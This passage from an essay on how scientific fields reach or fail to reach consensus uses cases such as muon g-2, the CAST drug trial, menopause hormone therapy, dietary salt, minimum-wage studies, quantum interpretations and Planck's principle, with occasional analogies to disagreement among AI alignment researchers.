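That claim comes from members of the winning side, but the other theorists did adopt the lattice method. CMD-3, a Russian experiment, counted more pion pairs than its predecessors and disagreed with KLOE, an Italian experiment, by more than five standard deviations. Aliberti, Aoyama and colleagues (2025), in *The anomalous magnetic moment of the muon in the Standard Model*, therefore decided that they could no longer meaningfully combine the collision data, and used only lattice results for the disputed term. Those results came from 17 papers by eight independent groups, according to Hertzog and Hoferichter (2025) in *The anomalous magnetic moment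 of the muon*.

The consensus prediction moved by about five times the error margin that more than 100 experts had given it. An error margin covers only the errors that people have thought to include, so the low probability of a fluke in 2021 did not tell physicists how likely it was that they had found new particles. The theorists knew that two of the experiments they relied on disagreed, and they had widened the margin to allow for this, but not by nearly enough.

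CERN Courier's *Fermilab’s final word on muon g-2* (2025) called the anomaly "severely undermined", though not yet finished. The prediction is still about four times less precise than the measurement, and the collision experiments still disagree. *Hybrid calculation of hadronic vacuum polarization in muon g-2 to 0.48%* (2024) avoids part of the problem by using collision data only at low energies, where all the experiments agree, and a lattice calculation for the rest. Lees, Poireau and colleagues (2026), in *A New Precise Measurement of the e+e−→π+π−(γ) Cross Section*, went back to the full data from BaBar, an experiment in California, and separated pions from muons by the angles at which they emerged. They checked the method on muon pairs, for which theory already gives a reliable answer. Their pion result agrees with CMD-3 and the lattice calculations but is 4.2 standard deviations from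 KLOE. This result makes the newer prediction more believable, but physicists still need to find out what went wrong in the experiments that disagree.

### A proxy that failed

Duhem thought that predictions were easier to test in sciences with less mathematical theory, such as physiology, because comparing them with the facts followed very simple rules. The comparison in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) was about as simple as such a comparison can be.

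People who have had a heart attack often develop extra, irregular heartbeats, and those who do are more likely to die suddenly. Doctors therefore often prescribed drugs to suppress the irregular beats (Echt, Liebson and colleagues, 1991, *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo*). The idea was sensible, but according to Wiki Journal Club, studies in the 1970s and 1980s had been too small to show whether the treatment helped people live longer.

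CAST began enrolling patients in June 1987. Doctors first gave each patient a drug openly, and kept only the patients whose irregular heartbeats it suppressed. They then assigned these patients at random to the drug or a placebo, and neither patients nor doctors knew who was getting which. In April 1989 the investigators withdrew two of the three drugs, encainide and flecainide, because too many people were dying. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) gives the final count after an average of ten months as 63 deaths among 755 patients on these drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo, or about one extra death for every 21 people treated.

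Everyone in the trial had responded to the drugs, so a defender couldn't give the most obvious explanation for the deaths, that the drugs had failed to suppress irregular beats. The one reasonable doubt left was whether the third drug, moricizine, might help patients at greater risk. The investigators changed the entry rules to find such patients and continued the trial, as *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) describes. In August 1991 they stopped that part too, again because of excess deaths. The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010) concludes that doctors should not use encainide or flecainide in patients like these, even though the drugs may suppress the irregular beats.

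Doctors used irregular beats as a proxy for the outcome they cared about because the beats were quicker and easier to observe. A proxy can predict an outcome well among untreated patients and still mislead doctors who try to change the proxy. The irregular beats may have been partly a sign of heart damage, which suppressing them would not have repaired. The drugs could also cause fatal rhythms that a count of the original irregular beats would miss. Alignment researchers take a similar risk when they use current models as stand-ins for more capable ones.

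### A trial that people still argue about

The Women's Health Initiative was larger than CAST and also measured serious illness directly, but doctors still disagree about what its results mean. In the 1990s, according to OPB's *The FDA removes a long-standing warning from hormone-based menopause drugs* (2025), more than one in four American women took oestrogen, alone or with a second hormone, progestin. It treated hot flushes, and doctors assumed it would also prevent heart disease and dementia. Much of the support for this assumption came from studies in which women who chose to take hormones had fewer heart attacks, but these women tended to be healthier and richer to begin with.

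The trial randomly assigned more than 26,000 women to hormones or placebo. In July 2002, after about five years, the investigators stopped the part that tested the combined pill. For every 10,000 women who took it for a year, there were about eight more breast cancers, eight more strokes and seven more cases of coronary heart disease than on placebo, and five fewer hip fractures. Prescriptions fell sharply among women of all ages, and the US Food and Drug Administration put a boxed warning, its most serious kind, on all oestrogen drugs.

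The women in the trial were 63 on average, while most women who want treatment for hot flushes are around 50. The trial therefore gave good evidence that older women should not take these pills to prevent chronic disease. It had too few younger women to give equally good evidence about them, but doctors and regulators applied the result to them anyway. Critics also point out that the trial used an older hormone formulation, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA to remove boxed warnings from hormone therapy for menopause*.

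In November 2025 the FDA announced it would remove the boxed warnings about heart disease, breast cancer and dementia from menopausal hormone therapy. It kept the warning about cancer of the womb lining for pills and other whole-body products that contain only oestrogen. The new labels will advise women to start such treatment before 60 or within ten years of menopause, according to Femtech Insider's *FDA Removes Black Box Warnings from Menopausal HRT Products* (2025). The FDA has since approved new labels for the first six products.

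Officials defended the decision partly by attacking the trial. HHS, the US health department, described the increase in breast cancer as statistically non-significant. That was just about true of the first report, but longer follow-up showed a clear increase among women on the combined pill, while women on oestrogen alone had fewer breast cancers than women on placebo. JoAnn Manson, one of the trial's lead investigators, made a better case for the change. She told OPB that the boxed warning scared everyone away, and that without it people might look at how the findings differ by age and health. *The FDA removes long-standing warning from hormone-based menopause drugs* (Perrone, 2025) reports that other doctors thought the FDA's process was flawed. The main American society of cancer doctors warned that women who have had breast cancer should still avoid whole-body hormone therapy.

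The FDA could change the labels without any new trial, so its decision doesn't settle the scientific question. More data might not settle the whole dispute either, because two women could accept the figure of eight extra breast cancers per 10,000 women a year and still disagree about whether relief from hot flushes is worth that risk.

### What made the difference

SNO and CAST settled their disputes most cleanly, and in both cases scientists knew beforehand what each result would mean. CAST's investigators had predicted that the drugs would reduce deaths, which made it hard for anyone to claim afterwards that the drugs were never meant to improve survival. By contrast, nobody had agreed in advance what a trial of women with an average age of 63 would imply for a woman of 50, so each side could decide after seeing the results. Such an agreement takes almost no effort, and it would probably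 have prevented some of the later argument.

Trust in instruments is harder to establish. Fermilab's physicists earned it with secret clock settings and separate analysis groups, but they could do this only for their own half of the comparison. The SNO team more cleverly found a quantity that didn't depend on the assumption in dispute. Of all these cases, this is the best reply to Duhem's point that an experimenter can't test one assumption alone, because it shows that she can sometimes make the others cancel out.

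Independent replication seems less essential than scientists often suppose. Failed replications quickly discredited cold fusion, and agreement between eight lattice groups made the new muon prediction credible. But nobody built a second SNO, and it would have been unethical to repeat CAST with drugs that doctors knew were killing people. Both experiments had strong built-in checks, and other kinds of evidence supported their results. Replication matters most when a surprising claim rests on one group's skill with its own apparatus.

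An experiment or trial has to measure the thing in dispute, in the people or systems the dispute is about, and no other condition is a good substitute for this. If CAST's investigators had counted irregular heartbeats instead of deaths, the trial would have favoured the drugs even if the rest of its design had been perfect, and a larger trial would only have made doctors more confident in them.

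## Why do some fields disagree for decades?

Scientists often stop arguing about a question without a decisive experiment. In 1994 the American sociologist Randall Collins (not the Harry Collins who studied Weber's bars) built a theory of consensus on this fact. He wanted to explain why the natural sciences have combined wide agreement with fast discovery since about the seventeenth century, while the social sciences have managed neither. Careful observation couldn't be the reason, because people had been doing it long before then.

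Collins attributed consensus in the natural sciences to research technology. Scientists inherit instruments, modify them, and discover new phenomena. For example, LIGO's detectors, which have arms 4 km long, descend from a small device that Albert Michelson built in 1881 to compare two beams of light. When instruments keep producing new phenomena, scientists earn more prestige by reporting the next one than by disputing the last. They therefore come to accept older results, though they may disagree about current research as much as anyone. Collins thought that social scientists had plenty of data but no such line of instruments, and that they would probably never reach much consensus without one.

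When scientists agree by moving on from a question, their agreement looks a lot like abandonment because they have not checked the old result. But if a scientist's next instrument relies on that result, she will probably notice if it is wrong, so her new work partly tests the consensus.

Each new model behaves in ways that nobody has studied, so alignment researchers regularly have new phenomena to investigate. But they can't leave their main dispute behind by turning to these, because the dispute affects which research they think is worth doing.

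### Agreement in vocabulary

Kuhn thought consensus makes rapid discovery possible, and Collins thought each encourages the other. On either view, fields with more consensus should also make discoveries faster. *Measuring Paradigmaticness of Disciplines Using Text* (Evans, Gomez and McFarland, 2016) tested this on the titles and abstracts of about 168,000 articles published in eight disciplines between 1991 and 2011.

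One measure of consensus is based on the assumption that researchers who agree on their questions and methods will keep using the same words. The score is 1 − H / log V, where V is the number of different words in a discipline's texts, H is the entropy, −Σ p log p, and p is each word's share of the text. Suppose a discipline used only four words. It would score 0 if all four were equally common, and about 0.32 if one made up 70% of the text and the others 10% each.

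To measure discovery, they compared the vocabulary of each three-year period with that of the next. If two periods each used 10,000 different words and shared 5,500, the discovery score would be 0.45. They measured stability by repeating the comparison with more weight on frequent words.

Physics, chemistry, mathematics and biology all scored higher on consensus than economics, psychology, sociology and political science. Consensus correlated with stability (R² = 0.95) and, less closely, with discovery (R² = 0.69), much as Kuhn and Collins would expect. But chemistry had the fastest turnover of words, and biology had faster turnover than physics. Sociology and political science changed faster than economics and psychology. Economics was more stable than biology and nearly as stable as mathematics. Evans and colleagues tentatively attribute this to economists' growing use of mathematical models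 and the barriers they have built around their discipline.

These scores are a rough guide at best. The physics sample for the last period had 17 times as many words as the sociology sample, and longer texts tend to score higher on this kind of consensus measure regardless of subject. Chemists may also have come first on discovery partly because they name so many new compounds. The researchers got similar results from broader samples and from phrases of up to five words. A more basic problem is that the method only detects whether people discuss the same things in the same terms, which a field can do for decades without agreeing on the answer. For example, an economist who writes that minimum wages destroy jobs uses almost the same words as one who writes that they don't.

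### Dietary salt

The World Health Organization advises adults to eat less than 2 grams of sodium a day, the amount in about 5 grams of salt. Supporters of this advice reason that salt raises blood pressure, and that high blood pressure causes strokes and heart attacks. Opponents accept that eating less salt lowers blood pressure, but they think that very low intakes do other harm and that a moderate intake is safest.

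Trinquart, Johns and Galea (2016), in *Why do we think we know what we know?*, collected 269 reports from 1978 to 2014 on whether cutting salt across a population prevents disease or death. Of these, 54% supported the claim, 33% contradicted it and 13% were inconclusive. Reports were more likely to cite others that had reached the same conclusion (odds ratio 1.51). For example, a report with a 15% chance of citing a paper from the other side would have about a 21% chance of citing a similar paper from its own.

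That bias is real but fairly mild, and it hardly justifies the researchers' description of a community divided into two silos. They also found that people in different camps rarely wrote papers together. This is partly a result of their method, because the researchers assigned people to camps by which reports they had signed, and co-authors had signed the same ones.

Their figures on systematic reviews are more troubling, because a systematic review should find all the relevant studies by fixed rules, and two reviews of the same question should therefore use much the same studies. Ten reviews of salt used 48 studies between them, but if one review included a study, another had only a 27% chance of including it too. For randomised trials the chance was 15%. Reviews that supported salt reduction included 44% of the supportive studies on average, while the other reviews included 23% of them.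 This shows that the reviewers disagreed about what counts as evidence, but not that they were biased, since an honest reviewer who happened to choose supportive studies would also reach a supportive conclusion.

They could easily disagree because it is very hard to keep thousands of people on different amounts of salt for years. Only 27% of the 48 studies were randomised trials, and most of the rest followed people who had chosen their own diets. The studies also measured different outcomes. Of the 54 that reviewers could have used, 33 reported deaths from all causes and 21 reported strokes. A doctor who trusts blood pressure as a proxy has a strong case against salt, but one who remembers CAST may want to count deaths. Blood pressure has a much better record as a proxy than irregular heartbeats, since drugs that lower it do prevent strokes, but this doesn't show how a very low salt intake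 affects the rest of the body.

The tone of the debate hasn't helped. O'Donnell (2016) wrote that few areas of public health provoke more strident readings of the research. Neal (2016), who chaired the Australian division of a campaign against salt, replied to the citation study by questioning "the reasoning skills of the non-believers". He also pointed out that almost every government and learned society with a view on salt recommends eating less of it. Their agreement would be stronger evidence if they had reached their views independently.

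In 2021 his team reported a trial of about 21,000 people in 600 Chinese villages, most of whom had already had a stroke. Those who switched to a salt substitute had 14% fewer strokes and 12% fewer deaths than those who kept using regular salt. This is good evidence that the substitute helps, but a quarter of the substitute was potassium chloride, and potassium also lowers blood pressure. The trial therefore couldn't show how much of the benefit came from eating less sodium.

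### The minimum wage

Economists still argue about the minimum wage despite having experiments on it, so a lack of experiments can't be the whole explanation for lasting disputes. In the late 1970s, about 90% of American economists in one survey agreed, some with reservations, that minimum wages raise unemployment among young and unskilled workers. Their simple argument was that employers buy less labour when it costs more.

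Economists can't assign wage laws at random, but they can look for natural experiments, in which a law or an accident changes conditions for one group and leaves a similar group alone. In April 1992 New Jersey raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 an hour, while neighbouring Pennsylvania kept the old rate. David Card and Alan Krueger surveyed 410 fast-food restaurants in the two states before and after the change. The average New Jersey restaurant gained the equivalent of about 0.6 full-time workers, and the average Pennsylvania restaurant lost about 2.2. Most of the 2.8-worker difference came from the fall in Pennsylvania, so the result depends heavily on the assumption that New Jersey's restaurants would otherwise have shrunk too.

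David Neumark and William Wascher collected payroll records from restaurants in the same states and found that New Jersey had lost jobs. Card and Krueger then used government records and found little effect either way. Later economists combined many such comparisons. In 2019 Doruk Cengiz and three colleagues studied 138 state increases since 1979 and found that about as many jobs appeared at or just above the new minimum as disappeared below it.

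This work made it much harder to believe that modest increases in the minimum wage destroy large numbers of jobs, and it ended a consensus among economists. In 2013 the University of Chicago asked a panel of prominent economists whether a federal minimum of $9 would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find a job, and 34% agreed while 32% disagreed. The earlier agreement had rested mostly on theory, and the economists of 2013 knew more, so the drop in agreement did not mean that the field had gone backwards.

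Part of the remaining dispute is about increases larger than any economists had studied. In 2019 the US Congressional Budget Office estimated that a $15 minimum wage by 2025 would eliminate 1.3 million jobs, but thought the number could be anywhere from about zero to 3.7 million. Another part is about values, since the same policy would have raised the pay of 17 million people. Only 11% of the Chicago panel opposed the $9 minimum as a policy, so some who expected it to reduce employment evidently did not think that was reason enough to reject it.

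Economists can also disagree about what a single natural experiment showed. In 1980 about 125,000 Cubans left the port of Mariel for the United States, and Miami's workforce grew by about 7% within months. Card found almost no effect on the wages of the city's low-skilled workers. Decades later George Borjas looked only at non-Hispanic men who had not finished high school and found that their wages had fallen by at least 10%. His critics replied that this group was tiny and that the official survey had changed which men it reached. The two sides disagreed about whom to compare, which is Duhem's problem again. More natural experiments will help only if economists can agree on which comparisons are fair.

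### Quantum mechanics

Physicists have excellent experiments on quantum mechanics and agree on the calculations. They describe a particle by its wavefunction, a mathematical object they use to calculate the probability of each measurement result. But they disagree about what the wavefunction implies about the world. Scientific American's *Physicists Can't Agree on What Quantum Mechanics Says about Reality* reports the results of a 2025 *Nature* survey that more than 1,100 researchers answered. The table lists the most popular interpretations.

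| Interpretation | What happens when someone measures a particle | Share of respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Copenhagen | The particle takes on a definite property that it didn't have before | 36% |
| Epistemic | The observer's information changes, which is all the wavefunction ever described | 17% |
| Many worlds | Every possible result happens, each in its own branch of the universe | 15% |
| Bohmian | The observer finds out about a particle that had a definite position all along | 7% |
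| Spontaneous collapse | The particle joins a large object, the measuring device, whose wavefunction quickly collapses by itself | 4% |

*Nature* had emailed more than 15,000 people, and those who care about interpretations were probably more likely to reply. But experts don't agree much more. MIT Technology Review's *Poll Reveals Quantum Physicists' Disagreement About the Nature of Reality* (2013) describes similarly scattered answers from 33 specialists at a 2011 conference. In the *Nature* survey, only 20% of those who had done research on the foundations of the subject chose Copenhagen, so people who study the question tend to leave the most popular answer without converging on another. A new generation doesn't seem likely to settle it either, because CERN Courier's *The measurement problem, measured* (2025) reports a diversity of views at every career stage.

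Physicists disagree about quantum mechanics mainly because its interpretations predict almost exactly the same results. In the 1960s John Bell worked out how to test whether particles both have definite properties before anyone measures them and respond only to their immediate surroundings. Experiments have since shown that they can't do both, so every interpretation has to give up something. Spontaneous collapse is easier to test than the others because it alters the basic equation, but Gibney (2025), in *What Does Quantum Mechanics Say About Reality?*, notes that no experiment has yet found evidence of the change. Even so, 58% of survey respondents thought experiments would help decide between the interpretations.

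Randall Collins's theory fits this case well. Most physicists have stopped pursuing the question of how to interpret quantum mechanics because they can build lasers and quantum computers without an answer. They also hold their views tentatively, with only 24% of survey respondents believing that their preferred interpretation is correct.

### Academic philosophy

Philosophers disagree more widely than any of these groups. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) reports a 2020 survey that 1,785 philosophers completed, or 23% of those invited. In it, 52% said the mind is physical and 32% said it is not. Between 31% and 37% chose each of the three main theories of ethics, and some chose more than one. At departments comparable to those surveyed in 2009, no position had gained or lost more than 7.5 percentage points by 2020.

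In *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?* (2014), the philosopher David Chalmers compares two lists of problems. Mathematicians have clearly solved about ten of the 23 that David Hilbert posed in 1900 and partly solved another seven. Philosophers have not reached universal agreement on any of the problems in Bertrand Russell's 1912 book *The Problems of Philosophy*. Chalmers explains the difference by arguing that mathematicians and scientists can start from premises that nobody in the field will deny, whereas a philosopher who dislikes a conclusion can nearly always reject a premise without giving up much.

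A well-known argument about the mind shows how easily philosophers can avoid a conclusion by denying a premise. It concerns zombies, creatures physically identical to human beings but without consciousness. According to the argument, if zombies are conceivable then they are possible, and if they are possible then consciousness must be something more than physical. In the 2020 survey, 16% of philosophers denied that zombies are conceivable, and 37% granted that they are conceivable but denied that they are possible. Only 24% accepted that they are both conceivable and possible. New data about the brain wouldn't obviously help, because a philosopher would need a further premise to connect the data to the conclusion, and others could deny that premise too.

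*Are Philosophers Absurd?* (2026) suggests that philosophers also keep disagreeing because they are reluctant to take one another's findings for granted. If they did, they might be able to combine answers to many small questions into an answer to a big one. This would surely save time, but a conclusion that depends on a premise a third of the profession rejects would convince only the other two thirds. The shortage of undeniable premises therefore seems to be the deeper problem.

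Values explain less of the disagreement than one might expect. In the survey, 82% of philosophers considered early abortion permissible and 75% considered capital punishment impermissible, but they split 42% to 41% on whether time travel is possible. They may agree about abortion because they have similar politics, and under Miller's test, that would count against treating their agreement as knowledge.

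### What people can agree on without an answer

Physicists who disagree about how to interpret quantum mechanics have the most common ground. They share the mathematics and know what each interpretation would require them to give up, and 86% of the *Nature* respondents agreed that trying to interpret the theory is worthwhile. Economists share methods. Neumark and Wascher disputed the New Jersey minimum-wage result by collecting better data on the same industry and did not object to comparing two states, which made the argument far more productive than one about theory would have been.

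Philosophers disagree even about some claims they are supposed to agree are false. Chalmers's example of such a claim is the old definition of knowledge as justified true belief. Someone who happens to look at a stopped clock at the right moment has a justified true belief about the time, but she doesn't seem to know the time. Yet in a survey Chalmers later ran with Bourget, 24% of respondents accepted or leaned towards the old definition. Philosophers may agree more on conditional claims, such as that anyone who thinks the mind is physical must reject one of the steps in the zombie argument, because people on both sides can accept those without giving up their own views.

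The salt researchers could have had more common ground. Reviewers from both camps could agree in writing on which kinds of study and which outcomes to count before they look at any results. They might still disagree about salt, but they would be judging the same studies.

A shared list of open questions is probably the easiest kind of agreement to reach, but it doesn't always lead to further agreement. Hilbert's list did because mathematicians already agreed on what a proof was and could recognise a solution, whereas Russell's readers had no such standard. Alignment researchers could probably draw up a list in an afternoon, but would need much longer to agree on what would count as an answer to each question.

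## Do scientists change their minds, or do fields wait for a new generation?

The German physicist Max Planck wrote in his autobiography that a new scientific truth usually triumphs because its opponents "eventually die" and a new generation grows up used to the idea, rather than because the opponents are convinced. The economist Paul Samuelson later shortened this to the claim that science progresses one funeral at a time, and sociologists call it Planck's principle.

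Planck was complaining about the reception of his own early work on heat, but the sociologist Peter Messeri pointed out in 1988 that this episode is a poor example of the principle. By Planck's own account, little more than ten years passed between his first failed attempts to get his ideas heard and their general acceptance. Wilhelm Ostwald, a leading opponent, was only five years older than Planck. Ludwig Boltzmann, whose work did a lot to persuade other physicists, was fourteen years older.

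If Planck was right in general, older scientists should be much slower than younger ones to accept a new theory, and a field's consensus should take about a generation to change.

### Darwin, oxygen and moving continents

In 1978 the philosopher David Hull and two colleagues, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond, tested the principle on British scientists' acceptance of evolution after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859. The small minority who still rejected it after 1869 were almost ten years older, on average, than those who had accepted it. But among those who had accepted it by then, age made no difference to how quickly they did. Overall, age explained less than a tenth of the variation in acceptance.

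These scientists accepted that species evolve, but many doubted Darwin's claim that natural selection was the main cause. Biologists broadly accepted that claim only in the 1930s and 1940s, after they had worked out how natural selection fitted with genetics.

The sociologist H. Gilman McCann found a stronger effect of age in the chemical revolution of the late eighteenth century, when younger authors were more likely to use Antoine Lavoisier's oxygen theory. But the earliest converts, between 1772 and 1777, were middle-aged men with close ties to Lavoisier. Younger chemists took the lead only after 1785, when the field as a whole was already moving to the theory.

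Messeri found this pattern even more clearly in the acceptance of plate tectonics, the theory that the Earth's crust consists of large moving plates. He read the publications of 96 North American earth scientists to find out when each began doing research that assumed continents move. Up to 1963, those who had made the switch were on average 19 years further into their careers than those who hadn't. The difference was 23 years in 1964 but began to shrink in 1966, as new evidence from the sea floor made the idea respectable. Eventually, younger scientists became more likely to switch than older ones.

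His explanation was that a heresy is risky for people who still need a job. A senior scientist with a secure reputation can safely support one, but a junior scientist may not be able to. Once the idea is safe, younger people adopt it faster because they are less committed to the old one. The biochemist Larry Moran makes a similar argument about biology in *Only Young Scientists Overthrow Old Concepts?* (2012). In his experience, established researchers accept a new idea first and then teach it to their students, while young researchers are too busy building careers to challenge much outside their own topic.

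Planck's principle may therefore describe the end of a dispute better than its earlier stages. Someone who sees only the end will find that most of the remaining opponents of the new idea are old, and may not notice that its first supporters were old too.

Still, these studies are limited because all three theories won. If eminent scientists had completely suppressed a good theory, nobody would have thought to include it. A scientist can also accept a new idea in principle and still discourage others from working on it. To find out whether leaders hold a field back in this way, a researcher would need to see what happens when they suddenly disappear.

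### What happens when a star dies

In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin studied this question in the life sciences. They started with 12,935 elite scientists in the United States, chosen for unusually large grants, many citations, major prizes or similar honours. Of these, 452 died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. Their median age at death was 61, and about two fifths died suddenly.

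To identify a star's fields, the economists took each paper the star had published as last author in the last five years of his or her life. In the life sciences, the last author is normally the head of the laboratory. For each paper, an algorithm from the US National Library of Medicine found others on the same subject by comparing keywords and the words in titles and abstracts. It ignored who had cited or worked with whom, so it did not select papers because their authors were the star's friends. For example, for a paper about how yeast forms spores by Ira Herskowitz, who died in 2003, the algorithm found 72 related papers, which the economists treated as one small field. The 452 stars had 3,076 such fields between them.

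Research on any topic tends to grow and then fade, so the economists also needed to estimate what would have happened if the star had lived. They matched the dead stars' papers to others from the same journal and year, with a similar number of authors and citations, whose last author was a living star of about the same age. One match for the yeast paper was a study of hepatitis C by Alan Perelson, who had finished his PhD within a year of Herskowitz. The matches gave them 31,142 comparison fields. Publication in the two groups had followed similar paths until the deaths, which makes it more plausible that the deaths caused them to diverge afterwards.

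After a star scientist died, former co-authors published 20.7% fewer papers in the field than the comparison would predict, while everyone else published 8.6% more. Neither figure includes the star's own papers. Because co-authors had written only about 11% of the papers, the field as a whole grew by about 5.2%, although chance could explain a change that small. *Scientific progress one funeral at a time* (2019), a summary from the American Economic Association, reports overall growth of around 7%.

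The fields were tiny. An average field received about three papers a year from people who had never worked with the star, so the 8.6% increase amounted to roughly one extra paper every three or four years. But the number of papers by these outsiders that were among the most-cited 1% of their year rose by 38%, while the number in the bottom three quarters barely changed.

Most of the extra papers came from people who had published little or nothing in the field, rather than from the star's old competitors. Few of these newcomers can have been new to science, because first-time authors wrote only about 1% of the papers in these fields. The newcomers worked on the field's central questions, but used newer ideas, often from elsewhere, and relied less on the star's work.

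Planck imagined a generation that had grown up with the new idea, but the newcomers were mostly people who could have entered the field earlier and hadn't. The effect also came mainly from the deaths of relatively young stars. When an older star died, the increase was small and could have been due to chance. If ageing leaders were the problem, their deaths should have had a larger effect, unless they had already lost most of their influence.

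Few of the stars were in a position to block outsiders. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 sat on the panels that judge grant applications to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), and three edited journals. Azoulay and his colleagues think that outsiders mostly stayed away by choice, because challenging a famous expert looked like a bad use of their time. The number of papers by outsiders rose by about 13% after the death of a star with more citations than the median, and by less than 4% after the death of one with fewer.

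Some barriers to outsiders persisted after the star's death. Newcomers were less likely to enter a field when the remaining researchers worked on a narrow set of problems, mostly wrote papers with one another, or received much of the field's funding. In fields where the star's co-authors were best represented on NIH panels, the number of papers by outsiders didn't increase, while it rose by about 14% in other fields. These are only correlations, and several are statistically weak, but all are in the same direction.

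The study measures papers, grants and citations, so it can't show whether anyone changed their mind or whether the newcomers were right. A false claim can attract many citations, including from people refuting it. The new papers did not generally overturn what the field already believed. The newcomers' total output stayed about the same, which means they moved effort from other topics, and those topics may have suffered.

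In a 2015 draft, Azoulay and colleagues concluded that star scientists tend to hold on to their position "a bit too long". They dropped that sentence from the published version and called the implications for society ambiguous, which is all their evidence supports. They also warned that fields with expensive equipment might work differently, because whoever controls the equipment can choose the successors.

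### How eminence works while everyone is alive

In 1968 the sociologist Robert Merton argued that eminent scientists tend to get more credit than unknown ones for similar work. He called this the "Matthew effect", after a verse in Matthew's Gospel about the rich getting richer. Credit brings better students, larger grants and more readers, which make it easier to earn more credit. One of Merton's examples was Lord Rayleigh, a leading British physicist, who submitted a paper that was missing his name. The committee rejected it as the work of a crank, and recognized its merits only after learning that he had written it.

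Jürgen Huber and colleagues tested this on a larger scale in *Nobel and Novice* (2022). They asked researchers to review a finance paper by a Nobel laureate and a little-known colleague, showing them only the laureate's name, only the colleague's, or neither. Rejection was recommended by 23% of reviewers who saw the laureate's name, 48% of those who saw no name and 65% of those who saw the colleague's. Editors and grant panels depend on judgements like these, so they can favour eminent people without intending to exclude anyone.

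Papers can become eminent too. *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (Chu and Evans, 2021) examined 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. When electrical engineers published about 10,000 papers a year, the most-cited 1% of papers received 8.6% of the citations. At 100,000 papers a year, the top 1% received 16.7%, and the bottom half's share had fallen from 43.7% to just over 20%.

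The ranking of the most-cited papers also changed less from year to year in large fields. Chu and Evans compared the order of each year's 50 most-cited papers with their order the following year. The correlation, which would be 1 if the order stayed the same, was about 0.25 in fields with 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 in fields with 100,000.

Their explanation is that people who can't keep up with the literature judge a new paper by how it relates to the ones they already know. So authors present their work as an addition to something famous, or avoid ideas that don't fit. New ideas also compete with one another for attention. Among papers published in 1980, a successful paper in a small field typically took nine years to reach the top 0.1%, as more people came across it. In the largest fields, the few papers that reached it typically took less than a year. An idea that needs time to win people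 over would have a much better chance in a small field.

An alternative explanation is that fields grow as they mature, and researchers in mature fields keep citing the same papers because those papers are good. Chu and Evans, in *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, accept that they can't rule this out, though field size still made a difference after they controlled for time. Their measure of originality is also open to doubt. It treats a paper as disruptive if later authors cite it without citing the work it built on. As reference lists get longer, later authors are more likely to cite both, so papers will look less disruptive even if their ideas are just as new.

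Chu and Evans also found that experienced researchers cited the famous papers more as their field grew. The field's current size mattered much more than its size when they entered it. If crowding changes how people behave mid-career, replacing them with younger people won't undo the change.

Age has some effect on which ideas scientists use. *Age and the Trying Out of New Ideas* examines nearly all biomedical articles published since 1946 and finds that younger researchers were more likely to build on new ideas. Papers with a young first author and a more experienced last author were the most likely to do so. According to The Jerusalem Post, researchers tend to go on citing papers from about two years before their own first publication. They may also pass this habit on. The University of Chicago's *New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age* describes pressure on young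 people in older teams and fields to adopt older ideas. But scientists can keep using familiar ideas without rejecting true ones. For example, an old geologist might accept that continents move and still spend his last ten years on the rocks he knows best.

### In defence of eminence

Merton thought the Matthew effect was unfair to individuals but sometimes useful to science, because a well-known name helps busy readers find important work. Eminent scientists can also get a field to act on what many of its members privately believe, as Garwin did with Weber's claim to have detected gravitational waves.

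Azoulay and his colleagues also suggest that leaders who control entry to a new field may help people build on shared assumptions instead of starting again each time. They add that the hope of leading a field one day may encourage young scientists to take risks.

The most common defence of leaders' influence is that they filter out weak claims, since most surprising claims are wrong. The superstar study gives some reason to doubt that they mainly do this. If stars had mostly been keeping out bad work, their deaths should have let in a lot of papers that nobody cited, but the increase was largest among the most-cited papers. This isn't conclusive, because the co-authors who stayed behind may have kept filtering, and citations are a poor guide to truth. Still, fame seems a poor filter because it deters people before anyone has seen their ideas, whereas a referee can at least read a paper before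 rejecting it.

Coordination is a real benefit, but it is only as good as the leader's judgement, as medicine's long mistake about ulcers showed.

### How long do scientists take to change their minds?

The time between a proposal and its acceptance can be misleading, because much of it may pass before there is good evidence. The table separates the time before good evidence from the time after it. The dates are approximate, and those for DNA come from Moran.

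| Claim | First serious case | Evidence that persuaded most of the field | Time from that evidence to broad acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species evolve | 1859 | Darwin's book, 1859 | About 10 years |
| Genes are made of DNA | 1944 | The structure of DNA, 1953 | About 7 years |
| Continents move | 1912 | Sea-floor and earthquake data, 1966–67 | About 5 years |

All three periods in the last column are much shorter than a scientific career, so the shift must have come mostly from scientists changing their minds. Trefil, a physicist, attributes the speed of the geologists' conversion to overwhelming data. But Xavier Le Pichon, who took part in it, recalls in *The “revolution” of Plate Tectonics* (2019) that scientists adopted the theory before anyone had fully demonstrated it, and set aside a few major observations that seemed to contradict it. They switched because it explained so much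 more than the alternative.

People who don't work on a question may take much longer to change their minds. Peter Mitchell won a Nobel Prize in 1978 for his theory of how cells store energy, but Moran says most major textbooks didn't explain it correctly until about 2007. He attributes the delay to the idea's difficulty, since it requires biochemists to change how they understand chemical reactions.

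Strong evidence also reduces the differences between people. In the earlier example, each result was only three times as likely under the new theory as under the old, and the sceptic needed three more results than her neutral colleague. If each result is twenty times as likely, she needs only one more, so they will accept the new theory at nearly the same time, whatever their ages.

When the evidence is weak, fields take no typical amount of time to reach consensus, and a new generation won't necessarily settle the question. Physicists began arguing in the 1920s about how to interpret quantum mechanics, and they still disagree, although everyone in the original debate has died. Alignment researchers who hope to outlast their opponents may find that the next generation has the same inconclusive evidence and splits over it in the same way.

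## How often do dissenters turn out to be right?

Scientists who hold a minority view often compare themselves to earlier dissenters who turned out to be right. Nobody knows how often dissenters turn out to be right, because nobody has recorded every claim that most experts rejected. Historians have closely studied some cases in which the dissenter was right, and found that experts can have good reasons as well as bad ones for resisting a true claim.

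### Continental drift

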